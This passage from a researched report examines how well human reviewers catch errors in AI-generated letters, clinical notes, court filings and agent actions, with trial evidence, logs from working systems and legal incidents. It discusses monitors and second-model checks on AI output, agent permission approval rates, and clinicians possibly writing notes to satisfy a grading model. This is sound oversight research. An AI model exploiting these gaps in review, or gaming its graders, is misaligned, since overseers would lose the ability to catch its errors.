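There is little other evidence on whether more time helps reviewers. AI Consilium notes that the physicians who did better with GPT-4 in the trial of management reasoning also took longer, so the extra time could explain some of their improvement. A forced delay did not help people search for rare targets, and the research on declining vigilance covers people watching screens rather than reading letters. Giving letter reviewers fewer cases is still a sensible idea, but little direct evidence supports it.

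### Arguments for the other side

Recchia and colleagues had more success with a remedy aimed at confirmation bias. In a separate experiment, 192 people each asked a chatbot four questions after recording their own guesses. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This group was right more often than the other half when the chatbot's answer was wrong, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

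People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, against 69% for those who had not read them. Chance could explain that difference, and the chatbot alone scored 75%. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer in general, which looks like broad scepticism, but they were not noticeably less accurate when the chatbot was right. Their confidence matched their accuracy less well than it did for people who had not read the arguments.

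A claims system could similarly show the strongest case for paying next to every proposed refusal. In the burst pipe claim, this might direct the handler to the endorsement on page nine, if the model generating the case for payment had found it.

Giving reviewers a list of things to check did not work as well. Half of the freelancers received AI-written research questions along with GPT-4's answer. They moved towards its wrong answers as much as the other freelancers did and less towards its right ones, so the questions made them more sceptical without helping them catch errors. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction, so a checklist written by an experienced claims handler could do better.

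### Training

Training is one of the most common remedies firms offer, but its effect on the catch rate is still unknown. Neither trial by Qazi and colleagues had an untrained group. In the trial of warnings, physicians in both groups had to have completed at least ten hours of training.

The people who questioned the chatbot in Recchia's experiment had a tutorial on cross-examining it, for instance by asking for specific facts before the main question. As a group they still did worse than the chatbot alone. But in 72 conversations the person reached the right answer after the chatbot first got it wrong, and in 40 of these the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Cross-examination can therefore expose an error if the model is inconsistent about it, but it will not help much if the model gives the same wrong answer however the question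 is phrased.

Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning had no detectable effect. Practice with feedback looks more promising than a lecture on automation bias, judging by Becker's results with rare targets and Berger's reanalysis of experiments on people and AI. Neither study tested people reviewing generated letters.

### Links to the evidence

Linking each statement to its source should help most with misquotations, because the handler can compare the sentence in the letter with the clause it relies on.

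A source can support an answer that is still wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* asked physicians whether each cited source supported the model's answer and compared their ratings with whether the answer was right. The answers included the citations, so this comparison cannot show which errors reviewers would have caught without them.

Links could even make confirmation bias worse. A handler who follows the link in the burst pipe letter will find an exclusion for gradual damage and feel that she has checked the refusal. It would be safer to show her every endorsement on the policy, whether or not the model used it.

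### Checks by ordinary software

An ordinary program can do some checks without a person or a language model. It can compare sums with the payment system and look up whether a cited court case exists, as reliably on the ten-thousandth document as on the first.

Software can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as a rule that an AI agent must not release a payment before someone has verified the customer's identity. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested automatic monitors that predict breaches of such rules and intervene. The monitors significantly reduced violations by AI agents and largely preserved their task performance. Language models reasoned much less accurately about the order of events as the events grew further apart and the rules more numerous. A firm that can write a rule precisely should therefore enforce it with a program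 instead of asking a language model whether the agent complied.

Checking open-ended statements is harder. Recchia and colleagues built an automatic pipeline that broke an answer into individual facts, searched the web for each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess the results. It was no more accurate than asking a model the original question directly. In a test on legal citations by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found most of the planted errors but apparently raised more false alarms than correct ones, and a lawyer would have to investigate every alarm.

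Firms can combine automatic checks with human ones. ClearBank's *Safeguarding generative AI use cases in a regulated fintech banking API* describes how the British bank tracks hallucinations numerically and always involves a person in evaluating answers. This description of the control's design doesn't show how many errors it stops.

### A second model that decides what people read

The most detailed proposal for finance comes from Joseph Breeden, a physicist who builds risk models for lenders. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025), he calls reliance on a human in the loop one of the great fallacies of AI oversight, because people miss rare errors and come to trust automated answers. He proposes keeping human reviewers but changing what they are given to review.

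Under his plan, a firm's risk staff list assertions that must be true of any compliant message. For the burst pipe letter, the list might include "the letter names the clause on which each refusal relies" and "the letter tells the customer how to complain". A second language model checks a sample of messages against each assertion, archives those that pass and sends the doubtful ones to a dashboard for a person to review. It also extracts figures such as interest rates and excesses from the messages and compares them with the firm's database.

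Using a second model to choose which letters handlers read could save a lot of reading. Suppose that Department A sends 10,000 letters a year, 500 of them drafted with faults, and a second model checks every letter, flagging 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the correct ones. Handlers then read only the 1,350 flagged letters. If they still correct 40% of the faulty letters they read and spoil 1% of the correct ones, about 350 wrong letters go out, compared with 395 when they read everything. Much of the improvement comes from handlers spoiling fewer correct letters. If the time saved allowed them to correct 60% of the faulty letters they read, about 270 wrong letters would go out.

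But if the second model tends to misread the same policies as the model that wrote the letters, and so flags only 40% of the faulty ones, about 430 wrong letters go out. That is more than if handlers read every letter, so the scheme works only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

Joseph Breeden replies that shared bias arises mainly from vague questions. If the second model is asked whether a message is ethical, it has to interpret ethics, and may do so in the same way as the first. A specific assertion leaves it less to interpret. This answers part of the problem well, but it doesn't deal with an assertion such as "the letter takes account of every endorsement", because a second model that cannot read a badly scanned page nine will also miss the endorsement on it. The list of assertions also covers only errors that somebody anticipated.

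His paper includes no test results. He is chief executive of Deep Future Analytics, whose services include AI monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the second model from another supplier may therefore help less than hoped. However, these models were answering questions, and Joseph Breeden wants his model to check answers against a list, so the findings may not apply to his proposal.

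Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that subtly incorrect solutions to programming problems were wrong, even when they could solve the problems from scratch.

The traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues comes closest to testing how a second model's warnings affect human reviewers, and the result was encouraging. But the researchers planted the errors, so none of the three models that set the colours had made them itself. Such errors are probably easier for the models to detect than errors all three would have made, so the lights might be less informative about the errors ChatGPT makes on its own.

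One advantage of Joseph Breeden's plan over traffic lights is that people don't read the messages that pass. If handlers still had to read every letter, they could read the green ones less carefully, as the NHS breast-screening readers seem to have done with scans when the AI gave no prompt.

### Choosing cases by the size of the loss

A firm can also select letters for review by what an error would cost. For example, a proper check that takes 15 minutes at £30 an hour costs £7.50 per letter. If 5% of drafts are faulty and handlers correct 40% of the faulty ones they read, each check prevents an average loss of £100 where an error would cost £5,000, but only £4 where it would cost £200. Counting the correct letters that handlers spoil would make checking even less worthwhile where errors cost little. Selecting letters this way directs handlers' time to the most costly errors, though it doesn't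 raise the catch rate on any one letter.

The calculation needs an error rate for each group of letters, including those that nobody normally reads. The insurer would have to check a random sample of the unread letters, or it would not find out if the model handled small claims badly.

The source of the firm's loss estimate also matters. Lowering the payment threshold from £10,000 to £5,000 would still miss the £900 offer to a customer who is owed £9,000, because the draft says £900. A £5,000 threshold based on the amount the customer claimed would send this letter to a handler.

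## Records of review in working systems

Software that supports human review usually keeps a record of it. The claims department's log might show that a handler opened the burst pipe letter at 10:14, changed two sentences and approved it at 10:16. If the insurer links the log to its complaints system, the combined records might also show that the customer objected five weeks later. Over a year, such records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and they come from people doing their real jobs.

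These records are hard to interpret. An edit shows that the handler changed the letter, not that she made it more accurate. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, about half of the physicians who edited a faulty draft left the error in. Time on screen includes time the handler spent on other things, such as a phone call, while the letter was open. A low override rate could mean that the model is excellent or that handlers approve whatever they see. Complaints come late, and mostly from customers who lost out, since customers who were paid too much rarely complain.

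The log also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Suppose handlers corrected errors in 200 of last year's 10,000 drafts. That 2% is the error prevalence multiplied by the catch rate, and different pairs of rates would produce the same log. The model might have made errors in 2.5% of drafts and the handlers caught 80% of them, which leaves 50 wrong letters, or it might have made errors in 10% of drafts and the handlers caught 20%, which leaves 800.

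### Drafted replies to patients

Several large American health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician can edit the draft or write her own reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies of such drafts. Most were simulations, but a few followed clinicians using the drafts in practice.

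In the live pilots, clinicians left most of the drafts unused. English and colleagues found that staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and Garcia and colleagues reported average use of 20%. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, physicians used 17.5%. The share rose to 35.8% in a follow-up period, but by then 17 nurses had joined, so the rise doesn't show that physicians trusted the drafts more. In the pilot by English and colleagues, nurses were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool. Clinicians in Afshar's pilot sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

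The drafts saved little measurable time. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing messages, although clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer replies. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern of low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings in a more recent review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

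Low use of drafts may benefit patients, because a clinician who discards a poor draft and writes her own reply avoids the draft's errors, even if she never identified them. An insurer that makes its handlers start from the draft loses this protection. But clinicians may also ignore drafts because they are in a hurry or dislike the tone, and the use rate doesn't show which reason applies.

None of the outcome measures Hu and colleagues list for the live pilots counts errors in the replies patients received. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, included in the same review, about 7% of drafts for cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. The pilots do not show what share of such drafts clinicians would have stopped.

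*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, suggests why clinicians change AI drafts so much. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. Of these, 144,000 were training data, though news coverage such as Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) leads with the full number. The researchers tested models on sets of 100 to 300 messages. A language model compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written, and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete. No clinician edited a draft in live use.

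The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions listing the themes of a good reply. On 100 partly synthetic messages, its drafts contained about 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only about 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. Clinicians would therefore rewrite a colleague's reply about as heavily as the model's, so much of the editing must reflect differences in judgement and style. A firm could be wrong to take heavy editing as evidence of careful review or of a bad model.

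Some differences mattered more than style. Models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in an estimated 2% of replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, and proposed treatment or tests in 82%, compared with 19%. A reviewer can catch a missing question only by thinking of it herself. In an example from Patient Care Online, a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, whereas her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

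### Clinical notes after signing

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinic note, which the clinician then checks and signs. Most evaluations measure the draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Physicians rated 356 of the notes for wrong inclusions, omissions, inventions and bias, and judged how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. The researchers also used the supplier's figure for how much of the text physicians edited.

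A survey like this can find faults in a scribe, but it can't measure the residual error rate. Physicians can report only the errors they notice, and they probably look harder when they have a form to fill in. Counting the errors that remain after signing would require comparing signed notes with recordings of the consultations. Such counts are hard to find in published work, so hospitals that rely on the signature have little evidence of how many errors remain.

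Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that the damage from a missed error can also grow after a clinician signs the note, because other clinicians and AI tools copy, summarise and code it. Their paper is a commentary and does not measure this effect, but the same could happen in a claims department. If the handler approves the wrong refusal, the claim file will record gradual damage as the cause. The next handler, or the model that drafts the reply to the customer's complaint, may then treat this as fact.

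### When the AI checks the person

Some of the most informative evidence from a working system comes from the reverse arrangement, in which a person decides and the AI checks. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o at each main step of the visit and displays a green, yellow or red light. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning she must acknowledge before she continues. After acknowledging it, she can change her plan or keep it.

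Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow light prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers the tool's introduction across nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it rated the records of 5,666 visits. From March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool, those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without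 it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

These figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters applied a demanding standard and often disagreed with each other, but by that standard many errors remained with the tool.

Patients whose clinician had the tool did not report clearly better results. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of this group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

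OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, selected the physician raters and employed several of the researchers. Random allocation and blinded rating limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the main result, but the company had an obvious interest in that result.

Penda's log shows how the tool came to have an effect. The software also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have the tool, so Penda could see which lights they would have received. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red light unresolved. Penda then coached clinicians and showed each of them how often they left a red light unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. In the first month the tool had no clear effect on treatment errors (a 4% reduction, with an interval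 from −3% to 11%). Penda also made the tool faster during that month, so the coaching may not explain all of the later improvement.

The raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red light for treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green one, so the lights identified riskier visits, but a green light did not mean that the care was right. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians did the rating and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. A firm that uses one model to prompt its staff and a similar model to grade them could also overestimate the reduction in errors.

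Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested almost the same tool later in 2025 in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (0.55 to 1.08).

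Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and the raw rates differed slightly in the other direction. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would require a trial of about 139,000 people. The results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a modest one.

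The Gates Foundation paid for this trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice during the tool's development, but had no role in the trial. A panel of Kenyan family physicians again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that the panel agreed the diagnosis or the treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high for these clinicians as for those without the tool.

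### Better notes or better decisions

Both Penda studies assessed the quality of clinicians' decisions from their notes. The AI also read those notes and prompted clinicians to make them more complete. In the first study, notes written with the tool were noticeably longer, and a fuller note can make the same decision look better.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 health workers who saw 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient. In the 491 visits with properly randomised labels, the physician then rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested patients for malaria, anaemia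 and urinary infections.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said the comments were helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The revisions also did not significantly increase detection of the confirmed infections and anaemia.

The tool would have looked like a success if the academic physicians' ratings had been the only measure. This casts doubt on any evaluation of review that relies on the finished document. An auditor who reads the burst pipe letter without the policy might also prefer the version that explains the wrong refusal at greater length. The result does not refute the Penda findings, because the health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and knew that their plans would not determine anyone's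 treatment.

The model could comment only on what the health worker had recorded. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had noted, its comments improved only slightly. Missing information therefore explains only part of the problem.

### Whether the order of checking matters

The Penda and Nigerian studies compared people whose work an AI had checked with people whose work nobody had checked, so they did not directly test whether the person or the AI should go first. Putting the person first may still be safer. If the AI then overlooks an error, the patient gets the care she would have received anyway, whereas a handler who starts with a wrong draft may be led away from a decision she would have got right. An alert can also be quick to verify. "Listen to the heart" takes a minute, as would "read the endorsement on page nine", whereas with a complete draft the handler must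 decide which parts to doubt.

But the person still has to judge the AI's advice, and people in both countries did this badly. In Nigeria, the model's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions further from the physician's choices as closer to them. Health workers followed about a third of them, and Abaluck and colleagues found that the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones.

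At Penda the advice was better, but clinicians underused it. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These must include at least half of the cases in which the clinician followed the alert partly, even if they include all the others. Agweyu and colleagues introduced no incentives to use the tool, so the trial may be closer to ordinary practice than the period of intensive coaching.

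Having the person work before the model can also take more time. The claims department bought its model so that handlers would not have to write letters, but under this arrangement they would have to write them all. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, it lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

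The likely benefit of an AI check depends on how often people make mistakes without it. Penda's raters found errors in a large share of visits, so the AI had many errors to catch. If experienced handlers get 95% of letters right, an AI check has far fewer errors to catch and many more correct letters it could wrongly flag. Handlers who keep seeing false alarms may stop reading the alerts. Penda found this in testing and relaxed its threshold for red alerts about missing medical history.

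One sensible compromise is for the AI to draft routine letters and check the letters that handlers write for costly or disputed claims. No study here has tested this division of work.

### Approving what an agent does

Some AI agents ask the user to approve actions before they take them, often dozens of times an hour. Their developers have the largest records of how users respond. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. The company said that people who approve so many requests may stop paying attention, and gave this as a reason to let software screen some actions instead.

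The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users had stopped paying attention, because a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless.

Users supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the Mills Review's terms, they had moved from approver towards observer.

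This may be a reasonable use of attention, since a programmer who watches the agent's overall direction and stops it when it goes wrong could prevent more damage than one who clicks "approve" on every command. It may also be a sign of complacency, or the people who kept using the agent may have been more trusting from the start. More interruptions don't show which explanation is right, because an agent that acts for longer on its own gives its user more to interrupt.

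The records come from a company that sells the agent, and they mostly concern software. Programmers can usually run tests to find a bad change and then reverse it. A bank that let an agent release payments could not assume that someone watching could stop a wrong payment in time.

### What financial firms report

Banks and insurers publish almost no records of human review, so the public evidence comes mainly from surveys. In the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey, firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

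In the survey released in October 2026, firms reported using agents mostly to support decisions that people still made. This survey and the other one covered different questions, so they do not show a trend in human involvement. Both also cover only where a firm has placed a person in the process, so a claims department that allows fifteen minutes for each letter and one that allows ninety seconds could both truthfully answer that a person makes the decision.

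## Incidents and lawsuits in which a person had signed off

A court or an angry client can force a firm to explain how an error got past its reviewers. These explanations are good evidence of how review fails, but not of how often, because nobody investigates the errors that reviewers stopped.

The remedy in each case depends on whether the review was nominal or a competent reviewer looked properly and missed the error. A firm can fix nominal review by giving the reviewer more time, better information or the power to say no. If a capable person had all three and still missed the error, the firm probably needs a different kind of check.

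### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, and some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that analysed a downloaded copy. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American cases (59%), and 587 (39%) involve lawyers. Many of these decisions contain only a warning, and the database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers.

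The proportions differ in Britain, where *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear, and the tracker includes suspected and disputed cases.

In both collections, the cases involving lawyers are evidence about professional review, because a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its accuracy. Most entries involve people who represented themselves and usually had no separate reviewer, so they provide no such evidence.

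Five lawyers signed in one of these cases, Lexos Media IP's suit against the retailer Overstock.com over patents on changing the appearance of a website's cursor. In June 2025, Overstock asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had left out part of the agreed definition of "cursor image". The court's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) and the sworn statements in Lexos's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026) describe what happened next.

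Sandeep Seth, who runs a small practice in Houston, drafted the response. He asked ChatGPT for an argument based on relevant case law, put some of its citations and quotations into his draft, and circulated the draft, meaning to check them later. By 4 July he had also asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour, thinking this would help it find the best cases. He added that material unchecked too. His mother and aunt were dying in hospital at the time, and he later said he had either believed the checking was done or been too distracted to do it. His colleagues did not know he had used AI.

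David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, received the draft on 7 July, the day it was due. He read all of it and understood the argument. No quotation or citation stood out to him, so he relied on the drafters and checked none of them. Before an earlier filing, he had noticed an incomplete citation, looked up the case and corrected it, but ChatGPT's citations looked complete.

| Lawyer | Role | What he did before filing | Outcome |
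|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Drafted the brief | Added ChatGPT's citations without checking them | $5,000 fine; must report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Michael Doell | Most junior lawyer on the case | Drafted parts of a related brief | Admonished, no fine |
| Kenneth Kula | Lawyer at the lead firm | Worked on a response about a different expert | $3,000 fine |
| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer | Never looked at the brief | $3,000 fine; must certify his firm's checking procedures |
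| David Cooper | Local lawyer | Read the brief but checked no citations | $1,000 fine |

The individual outcomes come from Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* and Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026). Minnesota Lawyer's *Kansas federal judge penalizes 5 lawyers for AI-generated fake legal citations* (2026) gives the range of the fines, from which Seth's fine can be worked out.

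Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table attached to their reply. One case, Hockett v. City of Topeka, did not exist. Its number belonged to a Social Security appeal before Julie Robinson, who was also the judge in this case. Several other cases were real but did not contain the quotations attributed to them. Lexos's account of one of these was close to the opposite of the actual ruling, in which the appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert opinion because it relied on a wrong definition.

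Joe's review was nominal, since he never looked at the brief. Doell's was nearly so, because his supervisors neither told nor expected him to check Seth's work. Cooper's is harder to classify. He was competent to check the citations and he did read the brief, though he had it for less than a day. But reading it could show him only whether the argument made sense, which it did. Any of the five could have searched for Hockett and found that it did not exist. The number of signatures may even have made a search less likely, if each lawyer assumed from the other names that somebody had checked.

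Review was also nominal in other cases. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* describes two lawyers who signed motions without reviewing them. Eight of the nine cases cited were invented. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a local lawyer in an Oregon case said he did not know the court's rules required him to review his out-of-state colleague's filings.

Errors can also reach the final document after a reviewer has noticed them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk noticed fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

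A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order containing a non-existent precedent, fabricated extracts from legislation and statements by fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The court explained that a law clerk had used generative AI and that the draft should never have been docketed. In October 2026 an appeal court took the case away from the judge. It is unclear from the Mississippi court's explanation whether the judge had read the draft and missed the errors or had not read it.

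### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules for penalising jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Cyber Daily reported that Deloitte's fee was A$440,000 and that the report's errors became known when Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues.

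A journalist then asked the department about the errors. His email, which appears in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, lists two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. The report also gave a real article the wrong title, and Fortune (2025) mentions a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

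Rudge had an advantage over most reviewers because he knew what his colleagues had written. Someone at Deloitte or the department without that knowledge would have had to look up each title, which is dull work but needs no expertise in welfare law.

Deloitte said it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but objected that nobody had told it AI had caused the faulty references. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. Fortune reported in October that Deloitte would pay a partial refund.

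In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This suggests a required check was skipped or was only a formality, rather than that a careful reviewer missed the errors. But Deloitte did not explain in its letters who approved the report or what that person looked at. The explanation also suits Deloitte, because it implies the firm's process would have worked if staff had followed it.

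After a second review under its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the references and stood by its findings and recommendations. Deloitte may well be right, but outsiders can't check its findings as easily as they can look up a book, because few people can repeat an analysis of the department's computer system.

### Doctors who signed health insurance denials

The two best-known American lawsuits about nominal review concern older software, not generative AI. In both, patients accuse a health insurer of refusing claims based on an algorithm's output, with doctors merely signing the refusals. Both insurers dispute the allegations.

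ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. When the two did not match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Patients sued in California in July 2023, in Kisting-Leung v. Cigna.

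Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. That may limit the harm, though a patient could still face the bill. If the reported times are right, the review was nominal, because a doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, mainly concerns whether staff had the authority to depart from an algorithm's predictions. The tool, nH Predict, estimated how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care because of those estimates, against the advice of the patients' own doctors. The health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted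 length. Staff under such a target might have had time to notice a wrong prediction but little authority to act on it. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only helps to plan care and that its medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025, the Minnesota judge dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth, leaving those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The following month, the California judge dismissed part of the Cigna suit and let the rest continue. Neither judge decided whether the allegations were true. Later proceedings or a settlement could have changed the status of either suit, so anyone who relies on one should check the court's docket.

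Several states have passed laws requiring human review of insurance denials. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an algorithm must not replace that person's decision. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent judgement. A doctor who approved denials in batches would struggle to claim that she had done this. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review. California requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically but does not require an equivalent review of the physicians.

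### An airline chatbot with no reviewer

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information that no person had reviewed. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812 and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal did not establish what technology the chatbot used, but the chatbot was probably not a modern language model, because the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released.

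An employee who knew the fare rules would probably have caught this error. One acknowledged that the chatbot's words were misleading, but only after Moffatt complained. Having an employee approve every answer before it was sent would have defeated the purpose of a chatbot, but the airline could have had someone test its answers to common questions beforehand.

Errors reached the public both with and without a human reviewer. Comparing this case with the others cannot show whether review helps unless one also knows how many answers were produced each way.

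### What incident records leave out

The October download of Charlotin's database had 361 American decisions from 2026 that involved lawyers, compared with 207 for the whole of 2025. The increase could mean that lawyers check less carefully, but it could equally mean that more of them use AI, or that their opponents have learned to look for invented cases. Nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-generated passages. If lawyers had filed 100,000 such documents over the same months of 2026, about one in 280 would have led to a decision in the database, and if they had filed ten million, about one in 28,000 would have.

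The records also over-represent errors that an opponent can easily check. The other side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up every citation, has the tools to do it and gets a clear answer. But a customer who receives the letter about the burst pipe may not remember that her policy has an endorsement, and she has no professional reading the letter on her behalf. Invented citations may therefore be common in the records mainly because they are easy to find, while mistaken refusals and subtle misreadings go unnoticed.

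The complaint against UnitedHealth puts the algorithm's error rate above 90%, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. But it also estimates that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% figure cannot be applied to all denials.

Finally, errors that reviewers catch almost never enter the record. Cooper's correction of an incomplete citation is public only because he later had to explain why he missed the invented ones. A firm whose reviewers stopped 99 invented citations and missed one would have the same single entry in Charlotin's database as a firm that had faced only one and missed it.

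### Who takes the blame

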